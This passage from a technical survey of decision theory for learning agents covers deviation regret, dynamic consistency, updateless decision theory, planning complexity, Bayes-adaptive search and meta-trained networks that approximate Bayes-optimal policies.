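where hₜ₋₁ is the history the agent actually had before step t, and Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … is its discounted reward over the next K steps. An agent does well if this regret tends to zero, or below, for every deviation in a chosen set.

Each comparison starts from the agent's real history, applies the deviation for K steps, and includes how the world reacts during those steps. The next comparison starts from the real history again. If K = 1 and the deviation always takes one fixed action, deviation regret is the average external regret per step. A larger K includes more of the world's reaction.

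For example, suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against the copying opponent, with γ = 0.9 and K very large. If the agent always defects, switching to cooperation would earn 0 once and 0.6 from then on, a discounted average of 0.54 instead of 0.2, so it has positive deviation regret. If it always cooperates, switching to defection would earn 1 once and 0.2 from then on, a discounted average of 0.28 instead of 0.6. Deviation regret therefore favours cooperation here, as policy regret does. But against the opponent that punishes the first move for ever, deviation regret tends to zero, because only the first of the T comparisons starts early enough to avoid the punishment.

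The agent can estimate deviation regret from its own stream. For each stretch of K steps, it weights the reward by how much more or less likely the deviation would have made the actions taken. Bowling and Elelimy prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c at every step. But the weights can be as large as (1/c)ᴷ, which is ten billion for c = 0.1 and K = 10, so the estimate may require an enormous amount of data.

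Bowling and Elelimy tried the measure on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, after removing the resets. They ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ten times for 50 million steps each. In every run the agent improved and then failed within the first 20 million steps. They used earlier versions of each agent's own network as deviations. After the failure, the best of these would almost always have earned more than the agent did from the same point in the history. The failed agents had therefore been able to represent a better policy and had lost it, which a falling average reward alone would not have shown.

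One objection to this comparison is that an agent that had applied the deviation from the start would have met different situations. Arora and colleagues wrote that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. Bowling and Elelimy reply that deviation regret clearly measures how much the agent would have preferred to apply the deviation in the situations it did meet. This requires no knowledge of the situations it would have met otherwise.

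They defend this choice with a two-state environment. Staying earns 2 per step in the starting state and 1 in the other, and switching earns −10. An agent that doesn't know the rewards has to visit the other state to find out whether it is better. At γ = ½, the agent should then stay there, because switching back would lose more than it gains. Policy regret still counts a loss of 1 at every later step, while deviation regret is zero from then on. If γ is above 11/12, going back is better under both measures.

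Bowling and Elelimy also concede that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Two agents meet different histories, so their regrets average over different situations. In their example, an uninformed first choice leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. An agent that happens to pick rock-paper-scissors will get more reward than a far better learner that picks Go. They argue that ranking the two by total reward wouldn't make sense either, because it would reward one lucky guess. Deviation regret can still show whether each agent has adapted well to the game it is playing.

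This reply depends on the first choice being uninformed. If a sign had shown which game lay in each direction, an agent that ignored it would have made an avoidable mistake. But that mistake affects only one of the T comparisons, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as T grows. The measure therefore can't replace policy regret or expected reward under a prior when the agent has evidence about an irreversible choice.

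An agent could also keep its deviation regret low by going somewhere with nothing to learn. To address this, Bowling and Elelimy suggest letting K grow slowly with T, so that the comparison eventually includes any slow way out. If there is no way out, they consider the agent to be doing the best it can where it is.

### A comparator that knows what is coming

None of the comparators so far learns of random events before the agent does. The comparator in *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (Polatov and Sabag, 2026) sees some of them in advance. The next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a *disturbance*, such as the day's demand for a shop's goods. The comparator sees the next k disturbances before it acts, while the agent sees each one only after acting. Both face the same sequence of disturbances, but their states can differ because each one's state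 depends on its own past actions.

Polatov and Sabag look for the policy with the smallest discounted regret over the worst sequence of disturbances. They don't expect this regret to vanish. For example, if the reward is for guessing the next disturbance, a comparator with k = 1 is always right, and no agent can match it. They use regret to choose among policies without assuming probabilities for the disturbances. A policy that minimises the worst-case cost is designed for sequences in which even a well-informed controller would do badly, whereas minimising regret puts more weight on sequences in which good decisions would have made a difference.

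To compute the policy, they run the comparator k steps behind the agent. By step t, the agent has seen every disturbance that the comparator used at step t − k, so it can work out what the comparator did then. The calculation needs only a short summary x of the history, which consists of the agent's current state, the comparator's state k steps ago and the last k disturbances. Let ρ be the comparator's reward at step t − k minus γᵏ times the agent's reward at step t. The remaining regret J then satisfies

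J(x) = min over a of max over w of [ ρ(x, a, w) + γ · J(x⁺) ]

where w is the next disturbance and x⁺ is the summary after it. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the only solution, because each round shrinks any error by a factor of γ. A separate backward induction covers the first k steps. The resulting policy depends on the history, but with a fixed and finite memory.

The number of summaries is |S|²|W|ᵏ, for |S| states and |W| disturbances. In a simulated shop with 40 stock levels and 24 demand levels, this is 38,400 for k = 1 and about 22 million for k = 3, compared with 40 states in the ordinary planning problem. Polatov and Sabag tested policies for this shop with average demand switching at random between a low rate and one three units higher. The ordinary planners assumed a constant average demand of 2 or 5. All the rewards are negative because they represent costs.

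| Policy | Low rate 4 | Low rate 8 | Low rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for average demand of 2 | −29.8 | −65.2 | −133.7 |
| Planned for average demand of 5 | −19.0 | −45.2 | −113.0 |
| Planned for the worst case | −57.5 | −51.4 | −72.2 |
| Least regret, k = 1 | −44.3 | −41.9 | −78.9 |
| Least regret, k = 2 | −39.9 | −38.5 | −82.0 |

The regret-minimising policies did best at the middle level of demand. At the lowest level, where demand averaged about 5.5, both ordinary planners did much better than these policies, especially the planner that assumed demand of 5. At the highest level, worst-case planning had a small advantage. Giving the comparator more foresight didn't always lead to a better policy. When demand was high, the policy designed against a comparator with two steps of foresight earned less than the one designed against a comparator with one step, because the best order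 then depended little on future demand.

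## When does the best plan made in advance differ from the best choice made later?

An agent that minimises worst-case regret can choose a plan before the first step and want to drop it at the second, even if it has learned nothing in between. A Bayesian planner avoids this if it maximises expected reward, uses one prior, keeps its weights on future rewards stable, and remembers everything. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may benefit from binding itself to its plan.

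*Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* (Galanis, 2021) defines two properties. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if a plan is optimal by its earlier preferences exactly when it is optimal by its updated ones. It satisfies *consequentialism* if its updated preferences do not depend on what it did before, on rewards it passed up, or on events that did not happen. An agent that maximises expected reward and updates by Bayes' rule has both properties.

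Dynamic consistency concerns preferences, so an agent's actions alone cannot show whether it holds. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) describes a hypothetical test in which the agent is asked at every step which plan it would pick if it had to commit to one now. The agent is inconsistent if its answers conflict. A *sophisticated* agent foresees such conflicts, so it treats its later choices as fixed and picks the best first step given those choices. It never makes a plan that it will abandon, but it may have to settle for a worse one. The value of commitment is how much the agent loses by settling, measured by the standard it had at the start.

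### Worst-case regret

With ten pulls of the two levers, the plan with the least worst-case regret tries the uncertain lever first with probability 0.87 and otherwise never tries it. Its regret is 0.52 whether the lever is good or bad. Suppose the random draw goes against trying. The agent pulls the steady lever, gets 0.6 as expected, and learns nothing about the other one. With nine pulls left, never trying the uncertain lever would lose 3.6 if it is good, and trying it would lose 0.6 if it is bad. If the agent now minimises worst-case regret over the remaining pulls, it chooses a probability q of trying so that

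3.6(1 − q) = 0.6q

which gives q = 0.86. The plan required q = 0. If the agent also counts the 0.4 it has already lost in the good case, the left side becomes 0.4 + 3.6(1 − q), and q rises to 0.95.

The original plan could include a 13% chance of never trying because, in the good case, the 87% chance of trying kept the average loss low. Once the draw has gone against trying, the agent no longer counts the other outcome. It then behaves as if its prior had changed without evidence. The least favourable prior gives the good lever a probability of 0.130 at the first pull and 0.143 at the second. A Bayesian who kept the 0.130 would stick to the plan, because at the second pull they would expect to lose 0.52 by trying and 0.47 by never trying.

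An agent that minimises again at every pull almost certainly ends up trying the lever, so its regret in the bad case is about 0.60. Sophistication hardly helps. Let r be the worst-case regret from the next pull onwards, which the agent's randomising makes equal in the two cases. Waiting one more pull then loses 0.4 + r if the lever is good and r if it is bad, while trying loses 0 or 0.6. Making the two regrets equal requires

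(0.4 + r)(1 − q) = r(1 − q) + 0.6q

so q = 0.4, whatever r is. The sophisticated agent therefore tries the untested lever with probability 0.4 at every pull, and its worst-case regret is 0.596. Commitment is worth between 0.07 and 0.08 to both agents.

In Hayashi's example, the agent does not randomise. It first decides whether to take option C. If it declines, it later chooses between A and B, having learned nothing in the meantime.

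| Option | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Largest regret against A, B and C | Largest regret against A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 5 | 5 | n/a |

The agent plans to decline C and take A. But B looked bad in state 2 because of C, so once C is gone, the agent prefers B. By the original standard, its worst-case regret is then 4 instead of 3, so committing to the plan would have reduced it by 1.

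Hayashi proves that this conflict between plans and later choices arises across a broad family of regret-based rules. To be fully consistent, an agent using one of these rules must maximise expected reward with Bayesian beliefs from its second decision onwards. Regret can influence its first decision only if information arrives straight afterwards. The theorem assumes consequentialism, which means that options the agent has given up no longer affect its choices.

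*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) examines what happens if regret still counts options that are no longer available. In its example, a student has two days before an exam that may be easy or hard. Suppose each day of play is worth 1, studying on both days gains 2.5 if the exam is hard, and never studying loses 1.5 if it is hard. Playing on the first day and studying on the second has a worst-case regret of 1.5, while studying on both days and playing on both days each have 2. The student therefore plans to play first and study second. After playing on the first day, if she compares only her two remaining options, studying has a worst-case regret of 1 and playing has 0.5, so she plays again. If she also compares them with having studied on both days, studying has a regret of 1.5 and playing has 2, so she studies as planned.

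Halpern and Leung prove that keeping forgone options in the comparison always prevents such reversals if the agent learns nothing new. Their plans do not randomise, but the plan for the levers depended on a random draw, and the agent learned something new when it saw the result. That is why counting past regret didn't prevent a reversal there. An agent restricted to deterministic plans would try the lever first, with a worst-case regret of 0.6, and have no reason to reconsider.

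Keeping forgone options does not ensure that an agent follows her plan when she learns about the world along the way. In another version of the exam problem, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard, and she abandons her plan to study whether it is or not. Halpern and Leung therefore add a condition on her beliefs, similar to one economists use for agents with several priors.

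### Several priors at once

An agent that cannot settle on one prior may keep a set of them and judge each plan by its lowest expected reward over the set. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) uses Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and the agent thinks that either 20 or 40 of the balls are red.

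| Bet | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.33 |
| Red | 0.22 |
| Red or yellow | 0.67 |
| Black or yellow | 0.56 |

The agent chooses black when offered the first two bets, and the bet on red or yellow when offered the last two. Now suppose the agent learns whether the drawn ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball is not yellow, each problem becomes a choice between black and red. The agent's plans require black in the first problem and red in the second. But if it updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the lowest chance of winning across the updated priors is 3/7 for black and 2/5 for red, so it picks black both times.

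In the second problem, the agent therefore ends up choosing the bet on black or yellow, and its lowest chance of winning falls from 0.67 to 0.56. It would give up as much as 0.11 of that chance to commit in advance, or to avoid hearing about the colour at all. Galanis proves that an agent never prefers less information to more if and only if its later preferences also hold in advance, which is one half of dynamic consistency.

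Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. Their update rules use the agent's original plan and options as well as the new information. In one of their examples, the agent gives equal weight to there being 20 or 40 red balls but dislikes the uncertainty. When it learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule would reduce the weight on 20 red balls to 0.42, whichever bet it had planned. Their rule makes the weight 0.46 if the agent had planned to bet on black and 0.38 if it had planned to bet on red or yellow, so the planned bet stays optimal each time. The approach also works for regret-based preferences. But two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they had planned different bets.

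An agent can keep both properties if its set of priors is *rectangular*, meaning that any probability the set allows for a piece of news can be combined with any beliefs the set allows after that news. In the urn, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 5/9 or 7/9, and the chance of black is then 3/5 or 3/7. Combining these freely gives black an initial probability anywhere from 0.24 to 0.47, although the agent knows that it is exactly a third. With this larger set, the agent prefers black or yellow (lowest probability 0.56) to red or yellow (0.53) from the start. This removes the conflict by removing the preference that caused it. For the kind of preferences in Hanany and Klibanoff's numerical example, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) find that the two properties are compatible in fewer cases than one might expect.

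Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the supposed conflict comes from misdescribing what the agent is planning for. If the agent thought it might hear whether the ball was yellow or might hear nothing, its original choice covered both possibilities, and dynamic consistency doesn't require that choice to match what it does after one particular report. Hill shows that if the agent expected to learn only whether the ball was yellow, consistent beliefs must be rectangular. This is a good reply when nobody has specified what the agent expects to learn, but a designer who has specified every possible observation still has to choose between restricting the set of priors and giving up one of the two properties.

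### Changing weights on the future

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter mention *hyperbolic discounting* as one explanation. It gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + κn). With κ = 0.2, the $110 is worth $15.3 in advance and the $100 is worth $14.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. After 30 days they are worth $91.7 and $100, so it takes the $100. Under the agent's original weights, committing to wait would gain it about $1.

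Lattimore and Hutter give the exact condition for avoiding such reversals. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for all t ≥ k

Exponential discounting meets this condition. If the ratio between the weights on two future steps changes, the agent will rank some pair of rewards at those steps differently before and after the change.

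An agent that keeps revising its plan can lose the entire reward. In one example, the agent can leave at once for a reward of 1/2, after one step for 2/3, after two steps for 3/4, and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next one plans to wait one step and take the 2/3. After that step, it prefers to wait another for 3/4. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never leaves and receives nothing. By its original standard, committing to the first plan would have been worth 2/3. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 plans to wait two steps for the 3/4, and does so.

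*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* attributes this kind of inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. But correct anticipation does not determine what a sophisticated agent should do here. It should leave now for 1/2 if it expects to wait at the second step, but wait now if it expects to leave at the second step for 2/3. Either expectation can be correct, because the choice at the second step depends in the same way on the choice at the third.

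Small departures from consistent discounting cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, up to an arbitrarily small remainder, the loss, measured by the original weights, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from each step to the next, plus their total change since the start. A small rounding error in an agent's stored discount factor will therefore not make it wait forever.

### A driver who cannot remember

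Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an absent-minded driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. His policy is therefore a single probability p of driving on, and its expected value is

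4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

When he comes to an exit, he tries to work out which one it is. Under the plan, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three fifths of the exits he comes to are first exits. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, its expected value seems to be

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to leave the highway more often than he planned, although he always knew that he would come to an exit. If he follows this reasoning at both exits, his policy is worth only 1. If he keeps adjusting p and his belief about where he is until they agree, he settles at p = 4/9, which is worth 1.19. Commitment to the plan would save him 0.33 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

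*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) denies that there is an inconsistency. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) explains that this analysis lets the driver control only his current action. Suppose he takes as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Reaching the second exit is then worth 2, so driving on now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to change the plan.

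This test confirms the best plan but does not always identify it. Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that several policies can pass the test when only one is the best plan. If the driver cannot randomise, no policy passes, even though never leaving the highway is still his best plan. The essay's solution is for the driver to remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out.

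### Counterfactual mugging

The driver's two choices are linked because he cannot tell the exits apart. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that this happens without anyone predicting what he will do. A predictor can similarly link the choices of an agent with perfect memory.

In the problem called *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

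½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying just loses $100. An agent that chooses the best action at that point will refuse, so before the toss it would give up to $4,950 for a way to commit itself.

If the predictor is right with probability a, whichever policy the agent has, the expected value of paying is 5,000a − 50 and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − a). Paying is better when a exceeds 0.505, so the predictor can be far from perfect.

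All four assumptions about the agent can hold here. The conflict arises because the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads, which the definition of an environment does not allow. Backward induction misses this dependence because it finds the best action after each history separately.

Under *updateless decision theory*, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward under its original prior and follows it after every history, so it pays after heads. Its actions still depend on an observation whenever this raises expected reward under that prior. With the two levers, for example, the updateless policy is the Bayes-optimal one.

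The main argument for the theory is that an agent that follows it never needs a commitment device and never has to avoid information, since its policy already includes the best response to anything it might learn. For the absent-minded driver, the theory gives the plan worth 4/3. The obvious argument against it is that, after heads, the agent gives away $100 knowing that it will get nothing in return. A sophisticated agent never plans to pay, so it doesn't break its own plan by refusing, but it also can't earn the $4,950.

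Counterfactual mugging also creates a problem for regret. Suppose a single coin toss at the start determines what happens at every later step. After heads, the predictor asks for $100 each time, and after tails it gives $10,000 each time if the agent would have paid after heads. Someone who knew the coin had landed heads would refuse, so a paying agent's regret grows by $100 per step after heads. A refusing agent's regret grows by $10,000 per step after tails. As with the locking doors, no policy has low regret in both cases. Unlike with the doors, the agent learns the relevant fact in time to act on it, but a policy that refuses after heads forfeits the payments after tails.

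### How long should an agent follow its prior?

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that priors can be badly mistaken, and that an updateless agent may stay committed to its early mistakes. This raises the question of how far back the agent should go to find the beliefs that determine its policy. The agent knew very little about the world when it started running, so a policy that was best given what it knew then could be foolish now.

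This danger is smaller than it sounds for ordinary facts, because the policy can respond to evidence. Suppose the mugging is repeated with a new toss each time, and the agent's prior gives equal probability to a fair coin and to one that always lands heads. A policy of paying after n heads in a row gains $10,000 if the first n − 1 tosses are heads and the nth is tails, which has a prior probability of ½ · 2⁻ⁿ. It loses $100 if all n are heads, which has a prior probability of ½ + ½ · 2⁻ⁿ. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only while 2⁻ⁿ is greater than 1/99, so the updateless agent pays after each of the first six heads and refuses from the seventh onwards. If the coin always lands heads, it loses $600 in total. An agent whose prior left out this possibility would keep paying forever, but an ordinary Bayesian with the same prior would also never discover that the coin was biased.

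The problem is harder when the predictor uses a mathematical fact, such as the parity of some distant digit of π, instead of a coin. An agent that has not calculated the digit may give each parity a probability of one half, even though one of them is impossible. The essay warns that an agent whose policy depends on its earlier beliefs about mathematics may follow a bad strategy for ever because it was once wrong about a calculation. The essay argues for an agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make from now on. Such an agent would agree in advance to pay in muggings it expects to face, but would refuse if it first learned of the arrangement after the coin had landed heads. The essay concedes that this agent could also commit itself too early if it could modify itself as soon as it was created.

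Another objection concerns agents that try to predict each other. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both yield and nothing if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. An agent known to yield to a firm opponent gives its opponent a reason to stand firm, so it may prefer to commit before it learns, or even thinks about, what the opponent will do. If it thinks the opponent will yield with 60% probability, its expected payoff is 1.8 from standing firm and 1.6 from yielding. If both agents reason this way, they both stand firm and get nothing, even though each did what was best under its own prior. This is called a *commitment race*.

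Defenders reply that an updateless agent can choose a policy that makes bullying unprofitable. If it stands firm slightly more than a third of the time against an opponent committed to standing firm, the opponent earns less than the 2 it would get if both yielded. The agent gets at most 0.67 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding. But this policy deters only opponents that predict it, and two agents with different ideas of a fair division may each punish the other for asking too much. The agent also has to decide in advance, using only its prior, which facts about its opponent its policy should respond to.

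*Open-minded* versions of the theory let the agent add possibilities it had not thought of to its original prior and then follow the policy it would have chosen with this larger prior. This corrects omissions, but it does not settle how the agent should treat a mathematical question that it had considered and has since answered. One suggestion in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is that, in a mugging repeated every day with the same digit of π, the agent would stop paying on the day it would have learned the digit if the predictor had never appeared. This limits its losses, but the agent has to estimate when it would have learned something in a history that did not happen.

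## Can such a policy be computed, or trained into a network with fixed weights?

For a stream with a fixed last step, backward induction always finds a Bayes-optimal policy, but it has to work through every possible history. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps. A computer that handles a billion histories per second would need 18 minutes for 20 steps, 37 years for 30 steps, and 38 million years for 40 steps.

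Comparing policies one by one would take far longer. Over 20 steps, a deterministic policy has to specify an action for each of the 1,048,575 histories it could face. With two options for each, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

Belief states can make the problem much smaller. If the two actions are levers that succeed or fail at unknown, independent rates, the agent only has to count each lever's successes and failures. In 20 pulls it can face 8,855 different combinations of counts, which a laptop can handle in a moment. But 50 levers have about 10¹¹⁵ combinations after 500 pulls. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes treating similar beliefs as one, which shrinks the planning problem but can lose some reward.

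### Problems that no algorithm solves quickly

A cleverer algorithm can sometimes avoid the search, as the Gittins index does for independent levers, but it is very unlikely that any algorithm can avoid it in general. When the planner knows every probability and the agent can see the state of a Markov decision process, standard methods find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that if the agent sees the state only partially, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when the planner knows every probability. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

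An agent with a prior over environments faces a partially observed problem, because it can't see which environment it is in. This alone can make planning hard, as a game with a logical formula shows. The formula is a list of m clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the agent and a coin flip alternately set its variables to true or false. The prior gives equal weight to m environments, and environment μᵢ gives a reward of 1 at the end if clause i holds, and 0 otherwise.

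Each environment is simple, since it checks only one clause. But the highest expected reward is 1 only if the agent can make every clause true however the coin lands. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so finding the value of the Bayes-optimal policy is at least as hard.

Restless bandits are hard to solve even when the agent sees the state of every lever and knows how each one changes. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. A short table describes each lever, but twenty levers with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proves that this version of the problem is PSPACE-hard even if the levers change without randomness. The journal version, *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control*, proves that restless bandits are PSPACE-complete. It also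 shows that some problems of controlling a network of queues require exponential time, whether or not P equals NP.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that when decisions continue forever, no algorithm can always decide whether a partially observed problem has a policy worth more than a given amount, whether the criterion is discounted, total or average reward. With discounting, a planner can get an approximate answer by ignoring the distant future. At γ = 0.99, it can ignore everything after 459 steps and be wrong by less than 0.01, but with two actions and two observations there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories of that length. Madani and colleagues prove that without discounting, even approximation is undecidable. For average reward, Jung and colleagues add that the standard method of repeatedly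 improving value estimates may never converge.

These theorems rule out a general method that takes any prior and returns the best policy in polynomial time, unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is false. The theorems are about the hardest cases, and many useful problems are easier.

### Planning by simulated futures

An approximate planner can concentrate on the part of the tree that matters most in the agent's current situation. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) do this with Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Before each real action, BAMCP repeats the following steps until time runs out.

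1. It draws one environment from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a future in that environment. At each simulated history h, it chooses the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average reward that followed this action in earlier simulations, N(h) and N(h, a) count the earlier visits, and c controls how much the search explores.
3. When it reaches a history that no earlier simulation has reached, it continues with a simple default policy until further rewards hardly count.
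4. It updates the averages for all the actions it took inside the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Posterior sampling also begins by drawing an environment, but it acts on that single draw. Because BAMCP combines many draws before choosing an action, it can account for the value of the information the action would provide.

The algorithm never updates its beliefs inside a simulation, which saves a great deal of computation. The noisy lever shows why no update is needed. Suppose 1,000 simulations pull that lever twice, and 500 of them use the good version. The first pull succeeds in about 400 of the good cases and 100 of the bad ones. Of the 500 simulations where it succeeds, 80% have a good lever, which is the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule. The second pull succeeds in about 340 of those 500, or 68%, which is also the correct probability under the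 mixture. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general proof, which requires that the search's choice of actions not depend on which environment was drawn.

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's estimate of the value at the current history converges to the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows, up to an error the designer can make as small as desired. The theorem requires a suitable c. For rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.95, any c above 20 is enough, but their experiments used c = 3. The theorem also doesn't give a practical number of simulations for a particular problem.

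BAMCP's method of looking ahead through possible future beliefs helped much more in some problems than in others. In tests with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP collected an average reward of 965 in a maze, compared with 818 for the best earlier method, and 32.7 on a large grid, compared with 21.8. On a simpler problem with two loops, it collected 387.6, compared with 386.0 for a method that just adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

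### Training on many tasks

BAMCP searches again at every step. Designers can instead do most of the computation in advance by *meta-training* a network with memory. They choose a collection of tasks and a probability w(μ) for each task μ. In each round, a training program draws a task, clears the network's memory, lets the network act for n steps, and adjusts the weights θ to increase the reward. After many rounds, the designers freeze the weights.

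The network can still adapt, because its memory m changes with each action and observation:

mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ; θ)

π_θ(a | h) = f(a | m(h); θ)

where m(h) is the memory after history h. These equations have the same form as the earlier ones for a learning algorithm, with the memory in place of the changing parameters. With θ frozen, the second equation defines a fixed history-dependent policy.

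In a recurrent network, the memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads a stored record of past steps called its *context*. When such a network improves its behaviour from the context alone, researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out that, with fixed parameters, any adjustment must come from the network's calculations on its context.

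Averaged over the training tasks, the expected total reward is

J(θ) = Σ w(μ) · V(π_θ, μ) = V(π_θ, ξ)

by Hutter's formula for the value of a policy in a mixture. Training on many tasks therefore maximises expected reward in the mixture environment, with the frequencies of the tasks as the prior. If training succeeds completely, and the network can represent a Bayes-optimal policy for n steps, it ends up with one, and so with the least possible Bayesian regret.

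Nobody has to write down the mixture or calculate a posterior. The probability of a history is a product of the network's probabilities for the actions and the task's probabilities for the observations, and only the network's depend on θ. The direction in which to change the weights is therefore

∇J(θ) = E[ (r₁ + … + rₙ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) ], summed over t from 1 to n

where hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t. The training program can estimate this average from sampled runs. It makes actions more likely if they belong to runs with high rewards and, relative to these, less likely if they belong to runs with low ones. The task itself can be a black box.

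### How close trained networks come

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks this way. For each set of levers, they drew every lever's unknown success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared each trained network with standard algorithms on 1,000 new sets and reported the average total reward. The best of k such levers has an average success rate of k/(k + 1), so these totals can be converted into approximate Bayesian regret.

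| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Posterior sampling | Optimism (UCB1) | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 41 | 14 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| 50 | 500 | 241 | 63 | 33 | 26 | 51 |

On short tasks, the network matched or beat human-designed algorithms. It could beat the Gittins index because that index is optimal for an endless discounted stream of pulls, not a fixed number, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. But with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network's regret was about twice that of the index policy.

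To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to copy the index policy's actions, and it then performed as well as that policy. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one found by training on reward.

Duan and colleagues also tested the network on Markov decision processes with ten states and five actions. Each task returned to its first state every ten steps, but the network kept its memory across these resets. In tasks of 100 steps, it collected an average total reward of 156, compared with 147 for the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 and 138 for posterior sampling. In tasks of 1,000 steps, for which it was trained separately, it collected slightly less than the other two, with 1,914 compared with 1,942 and 1,940. They suggest that the network did better on short tasks because it learned to stop exploring sooner when there was too little time to learn the whole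 environment.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues independently developed the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 tasks with two levers and 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new tasks. The network had lower regret than posterior sampling and an optimistic algorithm, but higher regret than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical setting may have done worse. The network did no better than chance when they removed the reward from its inputs.

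Their networks could also exploit relationships that held across tasks. In one group of tasks, the two levers' success rates always added up to 1, so each pull gave information about both. A network can learn this relationship from the tasks during meta-training, whereas a standard bandit algorithm uses it only if someone builds it in.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes successful training as producing a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using tasks for which they could calculate the optimal policy. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-lever tasks, each lasting 20 steps, and trained ten networks per task, which they tested on 500 runs. The networks' rewards and predictions were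 almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and separate training runs all converged to similar behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared how the trained network and the optimal agent store their experience. They trained a second network to translate one agent's memory into the other's and checked whether the translated memory led to the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the optimal agent worked well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained network stores unnecessary details. For example, an optimal predictor of coin flips stores the same counts after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the trained network can be in a different state after each sequence.

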